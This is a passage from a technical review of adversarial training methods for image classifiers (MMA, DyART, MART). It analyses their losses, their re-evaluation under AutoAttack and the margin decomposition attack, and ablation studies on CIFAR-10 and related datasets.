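The results support the claim about stability. Raising the cap from 12/255 to 32/255 lowered clean accuracy by about four points and raised the average by 2.5 points. Over the same range of ε, clean accuracy for PGD training with a gradually increasing limit fell from 79.39% to 38.80%, and the average fell from 28.45% to 19.88%.

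The evidence for balance is weaker. MMA-32 had a higher average than any single PGD model, but TRADES had a higher average than MMA-32. On MNIST with ℓ∞ perturbations, Ding and colleagues found that MMA had no benefit over PGD training with a gradually increasing perturbation limit, and suggested that the task is too easy to need a separate ε for each image.

Results in their appendix suggested that the direct attacks were missing some adversarial examples. Under the ten direct attacks alone, MMA-32 had about 50.2% robust accuracy at 8/255, and the transfer attacks lowered it by another 3.02 points. For a model trained without the additional clean loss, the drop was 7.39 points. Perturbations made for other networks therefore succeeded on images where attacks using the model's own gradients had failed, which can indicate gradient masking. Ding and colleagues thought masking unlikely because,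 on 100 test images, SPSA found no adversarial example where PGD had failed. SPSA estimates gradients from the model's outputs.

### AutoAttack's re-evaluation

In 2020, Croce and Hein tested the released MMA-32 model with AutoAttack and measured a robust accuracy of 41.44% at 8/255, down from the published 47.18%. The Mądry model had trailed MMA-32 in the original tests with 44.68%. Under AutoAttack it finished ahead with 44.04%, and TRADES was nearly 12 points above MMA-32.

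Two other MMA models lost less robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with Euclidean perturbations of up to 0.5, it fell only from 66.18% to 66.09%. On MNIST at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, it fell from 92.59% to 91.40%. The large drop is therefore not common to all MMA models. The norm may not be the only reason the Euclidean model lost less than MMA-32, because the Euclidean model's cap was twice the tested limit, while MMA-32's was four times.

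Results for the individual attacks show where the original evaluation fell short. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left MMA-32 with 50.12% robust accuracy, and the gradient-free Square Attack left it with 55.53%, so both were weaker than the original tests. The untargeted DLR attack did no better, at 50.26%, but the targeted version reduced robust accuracy to 41.74%, which is 8.52 points lower. The gap between the two DLR versions was only 1.75 points for the Mądry model and 0.94 for TRADES.

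An untargeted attack lowers the true class's score relative to the wrong class that currently scores highest. If several wrong classes have similar scores, the highest-scoring one may not be the one the attack can reach within the perturbation limit, and it can change from step to step. Targeted attacks avoid both problems by targeting the wrong classes one at a time.

All ten direct attacks by Ding and colleagues were untargeted. Together they took 1,000 steps per image, more than the 900 the targeted DLR attack takes, so a lack of computation can't explain the adversarial examples they missed.

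### Imbalanced gradients

*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) offered a diagnosis based on the margin loss $z_{\max}-z_y$, which many attacks maximize. Here $z_{\max}$ is the highest wrong-class score and $z_y$ is the true class's score. An attack can increase this loss by raising $z_{\max}$ or lowering $z_y$. The loss's gradient is the sum of the gradients of the two terms, and if they point in opposite directions, the larger one determines the attack's direction. The paper calls the gradients imbalanced when one term dominates in this way and leads the attack in a poor direction.

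Their toy example has a single input value, $x=0$, two classes, and an attacker who may move $x$ anywhere between −2 and +2. The model correctly predicts the first class at zero. Near zero, moving right lowers the true class's score quickly, while moving left raises the wrong class's score slowly. Suppose each unit moved right lowers the true class's score by 2 and the wrong class's score by 1. The margin loss then rises by 1 per unit, so a gradient attack moves right and ends at +2, where the model is still correct. The only successful attack lies to the left, and an attack that tried only to raise the wrong class's score would have found it.

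In an image, this conflict can occur separately for each pixel value. To measure it, Ma and colleagues defined the gradient imbalance ratio. They consider only the pixels where the two terms disagree about direction and split them into two groups, those where the $z_{\max}$ term is larger ($D_1$) and those where the $-z_y$ term is larger ($D_2$). Then

$$r_k=\sum_{i\in D_k}\left|\frac{\partial (z_{\max}-z_y)}{\partial x_i}\right|,\qquad \mathrm{GIR}=\max\left\{\frac{r_1}{r_2},\,\frac{r_2}{r_1}\right\}$$

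For example, an image with three pixels might have a gradient of (−1, 3, 1) for $z_{\max}$ and (4, −2, 2) for $-z_y$. The two gradients have the same sign at the third pixel, so the ratio excludes it. The first pixel belongs to $D_2$ with a net gradient of 3, and the second belongs to $D_1$ with a net gradient of 1, so the ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 would mean that neither term dominates overall. The ratio does not measure robustness, and it can change during an attack because it describes the gradients at one point.

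The margin decomposition (MD) attack works around the imbalance in two stages. In the first 20 of its 100 steps, it attacks only one of the two terms, alternating between raising $z_{\max}$ and lowering $z_y$ from one restart to the next. In the remaining 80 steps, it attacks the full margin loss, starting from where the first stage ended. In both stages, the step size starts at twice the perturbation limit and gradually shrinks to zero. A multi-targeted version repeats the procedure for each wrong class.

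Ma and colleagues tested 17 defenses on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, including the released MMA-32 model:

| Attack on MMA-32 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, untargeted | 47.96% |
| DLR, untargeted | 46.39% |
| MD, untargeted | 43.82% |
| Ordinary margin loss, each wrong class in turn | 42.74% |
| DLR, each wrong class in turn | 41.72% |
| MD, each wrong class in turn | 41.45% |

They counted a defense as susceptible to imbalanced gradients if MD lowered its robust accuracy more than two points below the result of the best existing untargeted attack. MMA-32, at 2.57 points, was one of six such defenses. Three of the others were the only models in Croce and Hein's tests with a larger gap than MMA-32 between untargeted and targeted DLR, so the two papers largely agree on which models appear too robust under untargeted attacks.

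For MMA-32, however, trying every wrong class accounts for more of the drop in robust accuracy than decomposing the loss. Targeting each wrong class in turn with an ordinary margin loss lowers accuracy from 47.96% to 42.74%, and decomposition then removes another 1.29 points. MD is a much better untargeted attack on this model, but an ensemble that includes both MD attacks reached 41.34%, only 0.17 points below AutoAttack in the same tests.

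The diagnosis does explain why SPSA gave false reassurance. SPSA estimates the gradient of a loss without computing it, and if that gradient points the wrong way, an accurate estimate will too. When Ma and colleagues ran SPSA with the two-stage MD losses on three other susceptible defenses, its success rate rose from 24.8% to 40.3%, from 28.2% to 45.6% and from 37.9% to 48.8%. They also ran the standard checks for gradient masking on four susceptible defenses, not including MMA, and found no clear sign of it.

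Ma and colleagues attribute the imbalanced gradients of MMA-trained models to MMA's perturbations, which stop at the decision boundary. Training pushes back the boundary with the nearest wrong class until another class is nearer, then pushes back that class's boundary. They argue that the distances to all the wrong classes eventually become equal, and the model spreads its remaining probability evenly over them. Its scores for the wrong classes then change little when pixel values change, so the true class's score dominates the gradient.

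Label smoothing has a similar effect by design, because it trains the model towards a target that gives every wrong class the same small probability. Ma and colleagues tested this by training the same network with and without label smoothing. Under ordinary adversarial training, smoothing raised robust accuracy against PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%, but this gain was an artifact of the attack, since robust accuracy against MD went from 44.70% to 44.54%.

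They ran no such comparison for MMA. The explanation rests on an analogy with label smoothing, and it doesn't account for the Euclidean and MNIST models, whose training perturbations also stopped at the boundary but which lost little under AutoAttack. Something else must contribute, perhaps the very high cap of MMA-32 or the flat loss surface that Ding and colleagues had already tried to correct. Training the same network with several stopping points and measuring how evenly each model spreads its wrong-class probabilities would help separate these causes.

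### DyART

Xu and colleagues kept MMA training's aim of increasing margins but changed the method. They started from their finding that ordinary adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from some vulnerable images but closer to others, which they call conflicting dynamics. They designed Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART) to resolve these conflicts in favor of the images with the smallest margins.

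Its loss assigns each margin $R$ a cost:

$$h(R)=\begin{cases}\frac{1}{\alpha}e^{-\alpha R} & \text{if } R<r_0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $r_0$ plays the same part as the cap in MMA training. Below it, the cost falls as the margin grows, and it falls fastest where the margin is small. An update that lowers the total cost must satisfy

$$\sum_i h'(R_i)\,s_i<0$$

where $s_i$ is the speed at which the margin of image $i$ grows and $h'(R_i)$, which is negative, is the slope of the cost. Consider two images whose slopes are −1 and −0.5. If the boundary moves away from the first at speed 1 and towards the second at speed 1, the sum is −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, and the total cost falls. If the two movements are reversed, the sum is +0.5 and the cost rises. The optimizer can still sacrifice the image with the smaller margin, but only if the other one gains more than twice as much.

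This preference is weak with the settings that Xu and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, α = 3 and $r_0$ = 16/255 (about 0.063 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1). The slope is −1 for an image on the boundary and about −0.83 for an image just inside the threshold, so the most vulnerable images count only about a fifth more than the least vulnerable ones. MMA's objective gives every margin below the cap the same slope, so the two cost functions are closer, at least on paper, than the motivation for DyART suggests.

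The gradient is a larger difference. DyART includes the scaling factor that MMA training leaves out:

$$\nabla_\theta h(R)=\frac{h'(R)}{\|\nabla_x m(\hat x,\theta)\|_q}\,\nabla_\theta m(\hat x,\theta)$$

As before, $\hat x$ is the nearest boundary point and $m$ the logit margin.

Finding $\hat x$ is expensive. Xu and colleagues used the FAB attack, which must consider the boundary with every wrong class at each step. They therefore replaced the maximum over wrong classes with a smooth approximation:

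$$m_{\text{soft}}=z_y-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{j\ne y}e^{\beta z_j}$$

With β = 1, this is MMA's soft logit margin loss with the sign reversed. An image's soft margin is its distance to the surface where this quantity is zero, and each step of the search takes the same amount of computation no matter how many classes there are. DyART uses β = 5, which brings the surface closer to the real boundary. In the earlier example with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, the SLM-margin was zero. With β = 5, 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.0102 is larger than 0.35⁵ + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.0062, so the image lies on the correct side and has a positive soft margin.

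The full loss adds ordinary cross-entropy on all unaltered images to the margin cost:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i}\mathrm{CE}(x_i,y_i)+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i:\,m_{\text{soft}}(x_i)>0}h\big(R_{\text{soft}}(x_i)\big)$$

Like MMA training, DyART applies only the cross-entropy term to misclassified images. An untrained network gets most images wrong and would have few margins to enlarge, so DyART begins with ten epochs of ordinary training, called a burn-in period.

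To check whether DyART reduces the conflicts, Xu and colleagues ran one step of DyART and one step of adversarial training on the same network and the same batch. On the network without prior adversarial training, the adversarial training step moved the boundary closer to 29.2% of the most vulnerable images, those with margins below 4/255, while the DyART step moved it closer to 15.3%. This is a clear improvement, but it describes a single update, and DyART did not eliminate the conflicts.

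### DyART's robust accuracy

For the main comparison on CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues trained every method themselves on a WideResNet-28-10, a wider network than the one behind MMA-32. They trained for 200 epochs, kept a running average of the parameters, and used early stopping on a validation set of 1,024 images. For each method, they chose the settings that gave the best robust accuracy at 8/255. These are some of their results under AutoAttack:

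| Method | Clean accuracy | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.65% | 79.08% | 71.24% | 53.20% | 32.94% | 16.12% |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 77.69% | 70.68% | 54.28% | 36.65% | 21.59% |
| MMA | 83.22% | 74.24% | 64.42% | 44.02% | 26.45% | 13.78% |
| DyART | 85.55% | 79.21% | 71.73% | 54.69% | 35.74% | 20.79% |

DyART had the highest robust accuracy at the three smaller perturbation limits, and TRADES had the highest at the two larger ones. At 8/255, DyART beat TRADES by 0.41 points of robust accuracy and 2.6 points of clean accuracy. It also beat ordinary adversarial training by 1.5 points of robust accuracy at that limit, with almost the same clean accuracy. DyART therefore offers a slightly better trade-off between robust and clean accuracy than either method.

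In Xu and colleagues' tests, MMA was behind ordinary adversarial training at all five limits, by 9.2 points at 8/255 and by 2.3 points at 16/255. In the original tests, MMA-32 had clearly beaten PGD-8 at 16/255, which was the main evidence for its claimed balance across attack sizes. Xu and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, and they tuned each method for 8/255 instead of for the average. But their MMA model scored close to the 41.44% that the released model scored under AutoAttack, so poor retraining is an unlikely explanation.

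On Tiny-ImageNet, which contains small photographs in 200 classes, Xu and colleagues used a smaller network, a ResNet-18. DyART had the highest clean accuracy (49.71%) and the highest robust accuracy at every limit. At 8/255, its robust accuracy was 18.02%, compared with 17.79% for MART, the next best method, and 16.76% for TRADES. On CIFAR-10 with additional images from generative models, DyART reached 93.69% clean and 63.89% robust accuracy. Most of the increase in robust accuracy from 54.69% presumably comes from the additional images, since the network and the loss were the same.

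### A component study from 2025

DyART changes several things at once, and its results don't show which of them matter. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, took it apart by comparing it with a simpler method, the large-margin loss that Elsayed and colleagues proposed in 2018. That loss estimates the margin from a linear approximation at the original image:

$$R\approx\frac{z_y(x)-z_j(x)}{\|\nabla_x z_y(x)-\nabla_x z_j(x)\|_q}$$

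and penalizes any margin below a target γ by $\gamma-R$. Differentiating the denominator during training would be too expensive, so the method treats it as a constant.

Brooks and colleagues started from this loss, restricted it to the highest-scoring wrong class, and added parts of DyART to it. They used CIFAR-10 and a VGG-16, an older and smaller network that suited their budget. To isolate the effect of the losses, they left out the parameter averaging and the generated images. From each search over settings, they kept the model with the highest clean accuracy and the one with the highest robust accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy (APGD-CE). The more robust models gave these results at 8/255:

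| Training method | Clean accuracy | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Large-margin loss | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| With burn-in | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential cost, λ = 25 | 85.15% | 26.78% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential cost, λ = 1000 | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| With FAB instead of the linear approximation | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
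| With FAB and the soft boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

Brooks and colleagues concluded that the burn-in period, the exponential cost and the accurate margin gradient all help, but that a more accurate margin estimate does not necessarily help. Their evidence is strongest for the gradient, because DyART is the only method in the table with substantial robust accuracy under AutoAttack. However, they inferred the gradient's importance by elimination, because none of their models added it alone to the simpler loss. DyART also combines the other components, while the intermediate models included only some of them.

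The evidence for the burn-in period and the exponential cost comes from APGD-CE, which is a poor measure of robustness here. A model whose accuracy falls from 49.26% under one attack to 0.13% under a stronger set of attacks has almost no robustness. At most, these two components made the models harder to attack with cross-entropy.

Even on that measure, the gain from the exponential cost may have come from a larger weight λ. With λ = 25, adding the exponential cost lowered the score slightly. The score rose only when λ increased to 1000, and Brooks and colleagues never tried the original cost with λ above 25. With α = 3, the exponential cost also has nearly the same slope as the original over the relevant range, so its shape should make little difference.

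The treatment of the denominator could explain why the simpler loss fails. If training treats the denominator as constant, it can appear to enlarge the margin by raising the scores in the numerator. Multiplying all the scores by ten scales the numerator and denominator equally and does not move the boundary, but training that ignores the change in the denominator still favors the larger scores. Larger scores also make the cross-entropy gradient vanish, and APGD-CE depends on that gradient. A higher λ would favor larger scores more strongly, which fits the large gap between the two attacks at λ = 1000. DyART lowers its loss at the boundary point, where multiplying the scores does not help. This explanation is untested because Brooks and colleagues did not measure the size of the scores.

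DyART also lowered VGG-16's clean accuracy to 72.81%, more than 16 points below ordinary training, whereas the WideResNet version kept 85.55%. The smaller network and the lack of parameter averaging may both have contributed. Brooks and colleagues did not train a VGG-16 with ordinary PGD adversarial training, so it is unclear whether DyART's 33.24% robust accuracy improves on that simplest alternative.

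## MART: the experiment on misclassified examples and the loss built on it

MMA training leaves misclassified training images unaltered. The experiment behind MART (Misclassification Aware Adversarial Training) suggests that this reduces robustness. Zou and colleagues tested whether misclassified and correctly classified images contribute equally to adversarial training, then designed a loss based on the result.

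### Three changes to how a network trains on misclassified images

Zou and colleagues first trained an eight-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with ordinary adversarial training, using 10-step PGD at ε = 8/255. The trained network classified 87% of the unaltered training images correctly. The other 13%, about 6,500 images, formed the misclassified subset. For comparison, they took an equally large subset of the correctly classified images.

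They then retrained the same network several times. Each time they changed the procedure for one of the two subsets and kept ordinary adversarial training for all other images. They measured robust accuracy on the test images with PGD-20.

| Change | Made to the misclassified subset | Made to the correctly classified subset |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the images without altering them | Robust accuracy fell drastically | It fell slightly |
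| Attack the images with one-step FGSM instead of PGD | It barely changed | It tended to fall |
| Add a KL term to the loss | It rose significantly | It rose by less |

The KL term is the one in TRADES.

The FGSM result is the least intuitive. A plausible reason for it is that the model is already wrong on a misclassified image and the loss is already high, so even a crude attack produces a hard training example. Zou and colleagues add that the attack must still solve the inner maximization with moderate precision. They conclude that for misclassified images the choice of loss matters much more than the choice of attack. That conclusion applies only to the strength of the attack, because not attacking these images at all causes the drastic fall in the first row.

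The first row is also evidence against MMA training's choice to leave misclassified images unaltered. However, the experiment left the same 6,500 images unaltered throughout training, even if the new network had learned to classify them. MMA training switches to an adversarial copy of an image as soon as the model classifies it correctly, so leaving misclassified images unaltered should do less harm there.

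### Misclassified or merely difficult?

The images that a network still misclassifies after full training are also its most difficult ones. They may be ambiguous, unusual or mislabeled, and most would lie near the decision boundary even if the model got them right. If the comparison subset is a typical sample of correctly classified images, most of it is easy. The two subsets then differ in difficulty as well as in classification, and the experiment can't show which difference produced the results. A better comparison would use the 6,500 correctly classified images with the smallest margins. If leaving those unaltered reduced robustness as much, the relevant property would be closeness to the boundary, and there would be no reason for a loss to single out misclassified images.

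The labels also come from a different training run, because Zou and colleagues divided the images by the first network's final predictions and then studied a second network. Early in training, the second network must have misclassified many images in both subsets, and by the end it may have learned to classify some of the "misclassified" ones correctly. MART, however, treats images according to the current model's predictions, which change from epoch to epoch. The experiment therefore supports singling out a fixed set of hard images, but only indirectly supports a rule that follows the current predictions.

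The first row is also ambiguous. Training on hard images without altering them could reduce robustness because the network no longer trains on the altered copies, or because it learns to recognize the clean images by fragile features. Deleting the subset altogether would help to separate these explanations. Zou and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing a small share of the training data did not reduce robustness. They say this appears to hold for correctly classified images but not for misclassified ones, although their experiment removed the perturbations and kept the images.

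Adding a KL term for a subset of the images also increases that subset's total weight in the loss. Some of the gain in the third row may come from this extra weight, regardless of the term's form. Doubling the cross-entropy on the same images would have been an informative control.

### From counting errors to a loss

Zou and colleagues derive MART from a measure of risk that only counts errors. Let $h(x)$ be the class the model predicts for an image $x$, $y$ the true class, and $x'$ the altered copy that the attack finds. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

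For a correctly classified image, the risk is the ordinary adversarial one, $\mathbb{1}[h(x')\neq y]$. For a misclassified image, they add a second indicator for a change of prediction:

$$\mathbb{1}[h(x')\neq y]+\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq h(x')]$$

Their reason is that the ordinary risk may be too hard to reduce directly when the model can't classify even the unaltered image. They want the model's output to be stable there at least. A correctly classified image doesn't need the second indicator, because $h(x)=y$ makes it identical to the first. A third indicator, which switches the stability term on only for misclassified images, combines the two cases into one formula:

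$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{1}[h(x_i')\neq y_i]+\mathbb{1}[h(x_i)\neq h(x_i')]\cdot\mathbb{1}[h(x_i)\neq y_i]\Big)$$

A model might classify a photograph of a cat as a dog. If it also classifies the altered copy as a dog, the risk is 1 + 0 = 1. If it classifies the copy as a deer, the risk is 1 + 1 = 2. If it classifies the copy as a cat, the risk is 0 + 1 = 1.

A perfect attack would never produce the third outcome, because it would always find an error within the perturbation limit if one existed, and the unaltered image is already an error. Under such an attack, the first indicator equals 1 for every misclassified image, regardless of the model's predictions on nearby images, and only correcting the clean prediction can remove it. Until then, the risk is lower for a model that consistently gives the same wrong answer than for one that switches between wrong answers.

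The formula also doesn't uniquely determine $x'$ for misclassified images. Every wrongly classified point within the limit solves the attacker's problem equally well, including the image itself, for which the stability term is zero. In practice, the choice of attack determines which point is used.

Indicators have no useful gradients, so Zou and colleagues replaced each one with a smooth quantity. Here $p_k(x)$ is the probability that the model gives class $k$, and $p(x)$ is the set of probabilities for all classes.

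| Indicator | Replacement |
|---|---|
| The model misclassifies the altered image | Boosted cross-entropy on the altered image |
| The prediction changes under attack | $\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\|\,p(x'))$ |
| The model misclassifies the clean image | $1-p_y(x)$ |

The MART loss for one image is then

$$\mathrm{BCE}(p(x'),y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\|\,p(x'))\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)$$

where λ sets the strength of the stability term and is the same for all images. The altered copy comes from PGD on ordinary cross-entropy, at the same ε for every image. Although a weak attack had worked about as well on the misclassified subset, it had tended to reduce robustness when used on the other one, so MART uses the strong attack throughout.

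These are the differences from the losses described earlier:

| Method | Label-based term | Term comparing clean and altered outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | CE on the altered image | None |
| TRADES | CE on the clean image | λ KL, with an attack that maximizes the KL divergence |
| MMA, without its added clean loss | CE on the altered image if the model is correct, on the clean image if not | None |
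| MART | BCE on the altered image | λ KL × (1 − $p_y(x)$), with an attack that maximizes CE |

### A soft weight instead of a hard split

MMA training treats two groups of images differently, so an image's treatment changes abruptly when it moves from one group to the other. The split also has no gradient, so training cannot optimize it directly. The weight $1-p_y(x)$ in MART changes gradually. If the true class's probability rises from 0.49 to 0.51 in a two-class problem, MMA training moves the image to the other group, while MART's weight falls from 0.51 to 0.49.

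This gradual weight is only loosely related to misclassification. It measures how unsure the model is of the true class. With ten classes, a model that gives the true class 15% and every other class less is correct, yet the weight is 0.85. A model that gives the true class 49% and one other class 51% is wrong, and the weight is 0.51. A misclassified image always has a weight of at least 0.5, but a correctly classified one can have any weight from 0 to nearly 0.9. If difficulty was what mattered in the subset experiment, weighting by uncertainty may even be an advantage.

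Ge (2023), in *Advancing Example Exploitation*, writes that MART's weight strengthens robustness learning on images the model easily misclassifies. Ge contrasts MART with SAT, another variation on TRADES, which reduces the weight of the label term for such images. ARoW, the subject of *Improving Adversarial Robustness*, has a regularizer similar to MART's and applies it more strongly to less robust images.

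MART also drops the individual perturbation sizes that Ding and colleagues used, and adjusts only the loss.

### Boosted cross-entropy

The label-based term in MART is

$$\mathrm{BCE}(p,y)=-\log p_y-\log\Big(1-\max_{k\neq y}p_k\Big)$$

The first part is ordinary cross-entropy, and the second penalizes the most probable wrong class. Zou and colleagues added the second part, which they call a margin term, because classifying adversarial images takes a stronger classifier than classifying clean ones. They say that other boosted losses could also work. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (2021), which combines its own weighting scheme with MART, describes the margin term as a regularizer that makes predictions more confident.

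With two classes, the only wrong class has probability $1-p_y$, so the second part is also $-\log p_y$ and the whole loss is twice the cross-entropy.

With more than two classes, the second part depends on how the model distributes the remaining probability among the wrong classes. Suppose the true class out of ten has probability 0.5. If a single wrong class has the other 0.5, the second part is $-\log 0.5\approx 0.693$. If the nine wrong classes share it equally, each has about 0.056, and the second part is $-\log 0.944\approx 0.057$. Cross-entropy is 0.693 in both cases. The model can therefore reduce boosted cross-entropy from 1.386 to 0.750 by spreading its wrong-class probability evenly, without becoming more confident in the right answer.

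The gradient shows when this happens. Let $m$ be the probability of the leading wrong class. For any other wrong class $k$, the derivative of boosted cross-entropy with respect to that class's score is

$$p_k\,\frac{1-2m}{1-m}$$

Under plain cross-entropy the derivative is $p_k$, which is always positive, so gradient descent always lowers the scores of wrong classes. Boosted cross-entropy treats wrong classes other than the most probable one differently. It lowers their scores by less when the most probable wrong class has a probability $m$ below one half, and raises them when $m$ is above one half. Suppose the model gives three classes probabilities of (0.1, 0.85, 0.05) and the first is correct. The gradient for the third class's score is 0.05 under plain cross-entropy, which lowers the score, and −0.23 under boosted cross-entropy, which raises it because moving probability from the second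 class to the third reduces the penalty.

This is a deduction from the formula, and Zou and colleagues don't present the loss this way. It matters because label smoothing, which also favors an even spread over the wrong classes, only appeared to improve robustness in the test by Ma and colleagues. Boosted cross-entropy only partly resembles label smoothing, because its minimum is still at a true-class probability of 1, where no wrong-class probability remains to spread. But adversarial training often leaves the true-class probability far below 1 on altered images, where the preference for an even spread could have an effect. Measuring how trained MART models distribute their wrong-class probability would show whether it does.

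### Where the emphasis comes from

The weight $1-p_y(x)$ is meant to concentrate MART's training on misclassified images. Two invented three-class examples, with λ = 5 and the first class correct, help show how far it does so.

| | Correctly classified image | Misclassified image |
|---|---|---|
| Clean probabilities | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) |
| Probabilities under attack | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.85, 0.05) |
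| Cross-entropy part of BCE | 0.92 | 2.30 |
| Added part of BCE | 0.69 | 1.90 |
| KL divergence | 0.209 | 0.072 |
| Weight $1-p_y(x)$ | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| λ × KL × weight | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Total loss | 1.92 | 4.49 |

The misclassified image has more than twice the loss of the correctly classified one, but the weighted KL term does not contribute to the difference. The misclassified image's weight is 2.7 times as large, but its KL divergence is 2.9 times smaller, so the weighted terms are nearly equal. Its KL divergence is smaller because the model already gave the wrong class a fairly high probability and the attack only raised it, whereas the attack on the correctly classified image changed the predicted class.

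The difference comes entirely from boosted cross-entropy, which doesn't use the clean prediction. Plain cross-entropy on the altered images, the loss used in ordinary adversarial training, already differs by a factor of 2.5.

Loss values can mislead because training follows gradients, but the gradient with respect to the true class's score on the altered image leads to a similar conclusion. Plain cross-entropy pushes that score up with a gradient of magnitude 0.6 for the correctly classified image and 0.9 for the misclassified one, a ratio of 1.5. Under the full MART loss, the magnitudes are 1.45 and 1.87, a ratio of about 1.3. By this measure, MART emphasizes the misclassified image, relative to the correctly classified one, slightly less than ordinary adversarial training does.

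If we remove the weight and keep λ at 5, the strengths become 2.5 and 1.97, and the correctly classified image has the larger one. An unweighted KL term has the most effect where an attack changes the output most, which tends to be on images the model classified correctly. In these examples, the weight keeps the KL term from shifting emphasis away from the misclassified image, and that emphasis comes from boosted cross-entropy. *A3T* similarly describes the weight as lowering the impact of correctly classified images. Different probabilities would give different ratios, and finding the average effect would require measurements over a whole training set.

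### Stability around a wrong prediction

Researchers disagree about whether to use a KL term on misclassified images. Dong (2023) argues in *The Enemy of My Enemy Is My Friend* that making the outputs on clean and altered images agree can be harmful when the clean prediction is wrong. This objection applies more to MART than to TRADES, because MART's KL term gives the most weight to those images. According to *A3T*, MART therefore fills the space around a misclassified image with training samples of both the true class and the wrongly predicted one.

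For the misclassified image in the table, the KL term helps on the altered copy by pulling the true class's probability from 0.1 towards the clean value of 0.2. Boosted cross-entropy pulls in the same direction, but the KL term stops pulling at 0.2.

The KL term also has a gradient on the clean image, which causes the effect Dong warns about. Changing either output can reduce the KL term, so training also pulls the clean prediction towards the prediction on the altered image, where the true class has even less probability. With λ = 5 and a weight of 0.8, this pushes the true class's clean score down with a strength of about 0.50. TRADES has cross-entropy on the clean image to oppose such a push, but MART has no label-based term there.

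It does have an indirect defense. Boosted cross-entropy pushes up the true class's score on the altered copy with a strength of about 1.47, and much of that improvement should carry over to the clean image, because the two images are nearly identical and the same network processes both. The subset experiment also found that the KL term increased robust accuracy most when applied to misclassified images. This is evidence against the objection with respect to robustness, but Zou and colleagues did not report clean accuracy for that experiment, which is where the downward push should do most harm.

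The loss can also affect the clean prediction through the weight if gradients pass through it, because raising $p_y(x)$ shrinks the weight and so reduces the loss. An implementation could prevent this by treating the weight as a constant ("detaching" it), and the formula doesn't show which version is intended. Zou and colleagues say that the model can learn the soft decision jointly during training, which implies that gradients pass through. The code for *Friendly Adversarial Training* contains a MART loss, attributed in a comment to their repository, that detaches neither the weight nor the clean probabilities in the KL term.

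For the misclassified image in the table, the gradient through the weight pushes the true class's clean score up with a strength of only 0.06, against a downward push of 0.50. For the correctly classified image, the upward push is 0.22 and the downward push is 0.37. The regularizer therefore lowers the true class's clean score in both examples, even with gradients passing through the weight, and the compensation is weakest for the misclassified image. Detaching the weight removes this compensation, so the model trains on a slightly different loss from the one in that code.

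The same code adds small constants for numerical stability. It computes the second part of boosted cross-entropy as the negative logarithm of 1.0001 minus the probability of the most likely wrong class, which caps that part at about 9.2. Without the constant, it would grow without limit as that probability approached 1.

### Removing and replacing the parts

Zou and colleagues tested the components of MART on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. They used λ = 6, trained with 10-step PGD at ε = 8/255, and measured robust accuracy under PGD-20 over about 100 epochs.

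Removing the weight, the KL term or both reduced robust accuracy significantly. The weight helped throughout training, while the KL term mainly limited overfitting after epoch 80, when the learning rate was already low.

The test that removes the weight while leaving λ at 6 has a confound. It changes which images the KL term favors, but it also makes the term much stronger overall, because every weight rises to 1. In the two worked examples, an unweighted KL term would need λ of about 2.1 to contribute the same total as the weighted term with λ = 5. Comparing the weighted loss with an unweighted version at its own best λ would show whether focusing the KL term on uncertain images helps by itself.

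Replacing boosted cross-entropy with plain cross-entropy lowered robust accuracy throughout training. Zou and colleagues attribute this to insufficient learning with cross-entropy. But the replacement also weakens the label-based term relative to the KL term, because boosted cross-entropy is larger than plain cross-entropy, and exactly double with two classes. Doubling the plain cross-entropy would control for much of that. The choice of attack also matters, because PGD-20 on cross-entropy is the kind of test that overstated the benefit of label smoothing.

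Computing boosted cross-entropy on clean images instead of adversarial ones left the KL term as the only part of the loss that used adversarial images, and the network overfitted severely late in training. Replacing cross-entropy with KL divergence in the inner maximization, as TRADES does, did not help, which agrees with the finding that the details of the attack matter little.

Zou and colleagues also varied how many training images received the weighted KL term. They applied it to 0%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the images, chosen at random, and kept boosted cross-entropy on all of them. Robust accuracy rose steadily with the percentage, which they take as confirmation that distinguishing misclassified from correctly classified images is beneficial. But because the images were chosen at random, the result would look the same if the KL term simply helped on every kind of image. A more direct test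 would apply the term only to misclassified images in one run and only to correctly classified images in another, as the original subset experiment did with a fixed division.

Finally, they varied λ from 0.5 to 50 for both MART and TRADES. MART had higher robust accuracy across the range and was less sensitive to λ. Some of that stability probably follows from the formula. For an image whose true class has a clean probability of 0.9, the weight is 0.1, so λ = 50 acts like λ = 5 in an unweighted loss. The same increase in λ therefore changes the MART loss less than the TRADES loss, at least on images that the model classifies confidently. Whatever the cause, MART users have less need to search for the right λ.

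### Training with unlabeled images

Extra images improve adversarial training even when nobody has labeled them, and MART extends to this setting with little change. Following RST, an earlier method that applies the TRADES loss to unlabeled data, Zou and colleagues proceed in two stages:

1. Train an ordinary, non-robust model on the labeled images and use its predictions as labels (pseudo-labels) for the unlabeled ones.
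2. Train the robust model on both sets with the MART loss, multiplying the total loss on the unlabeled set by a constant γ.

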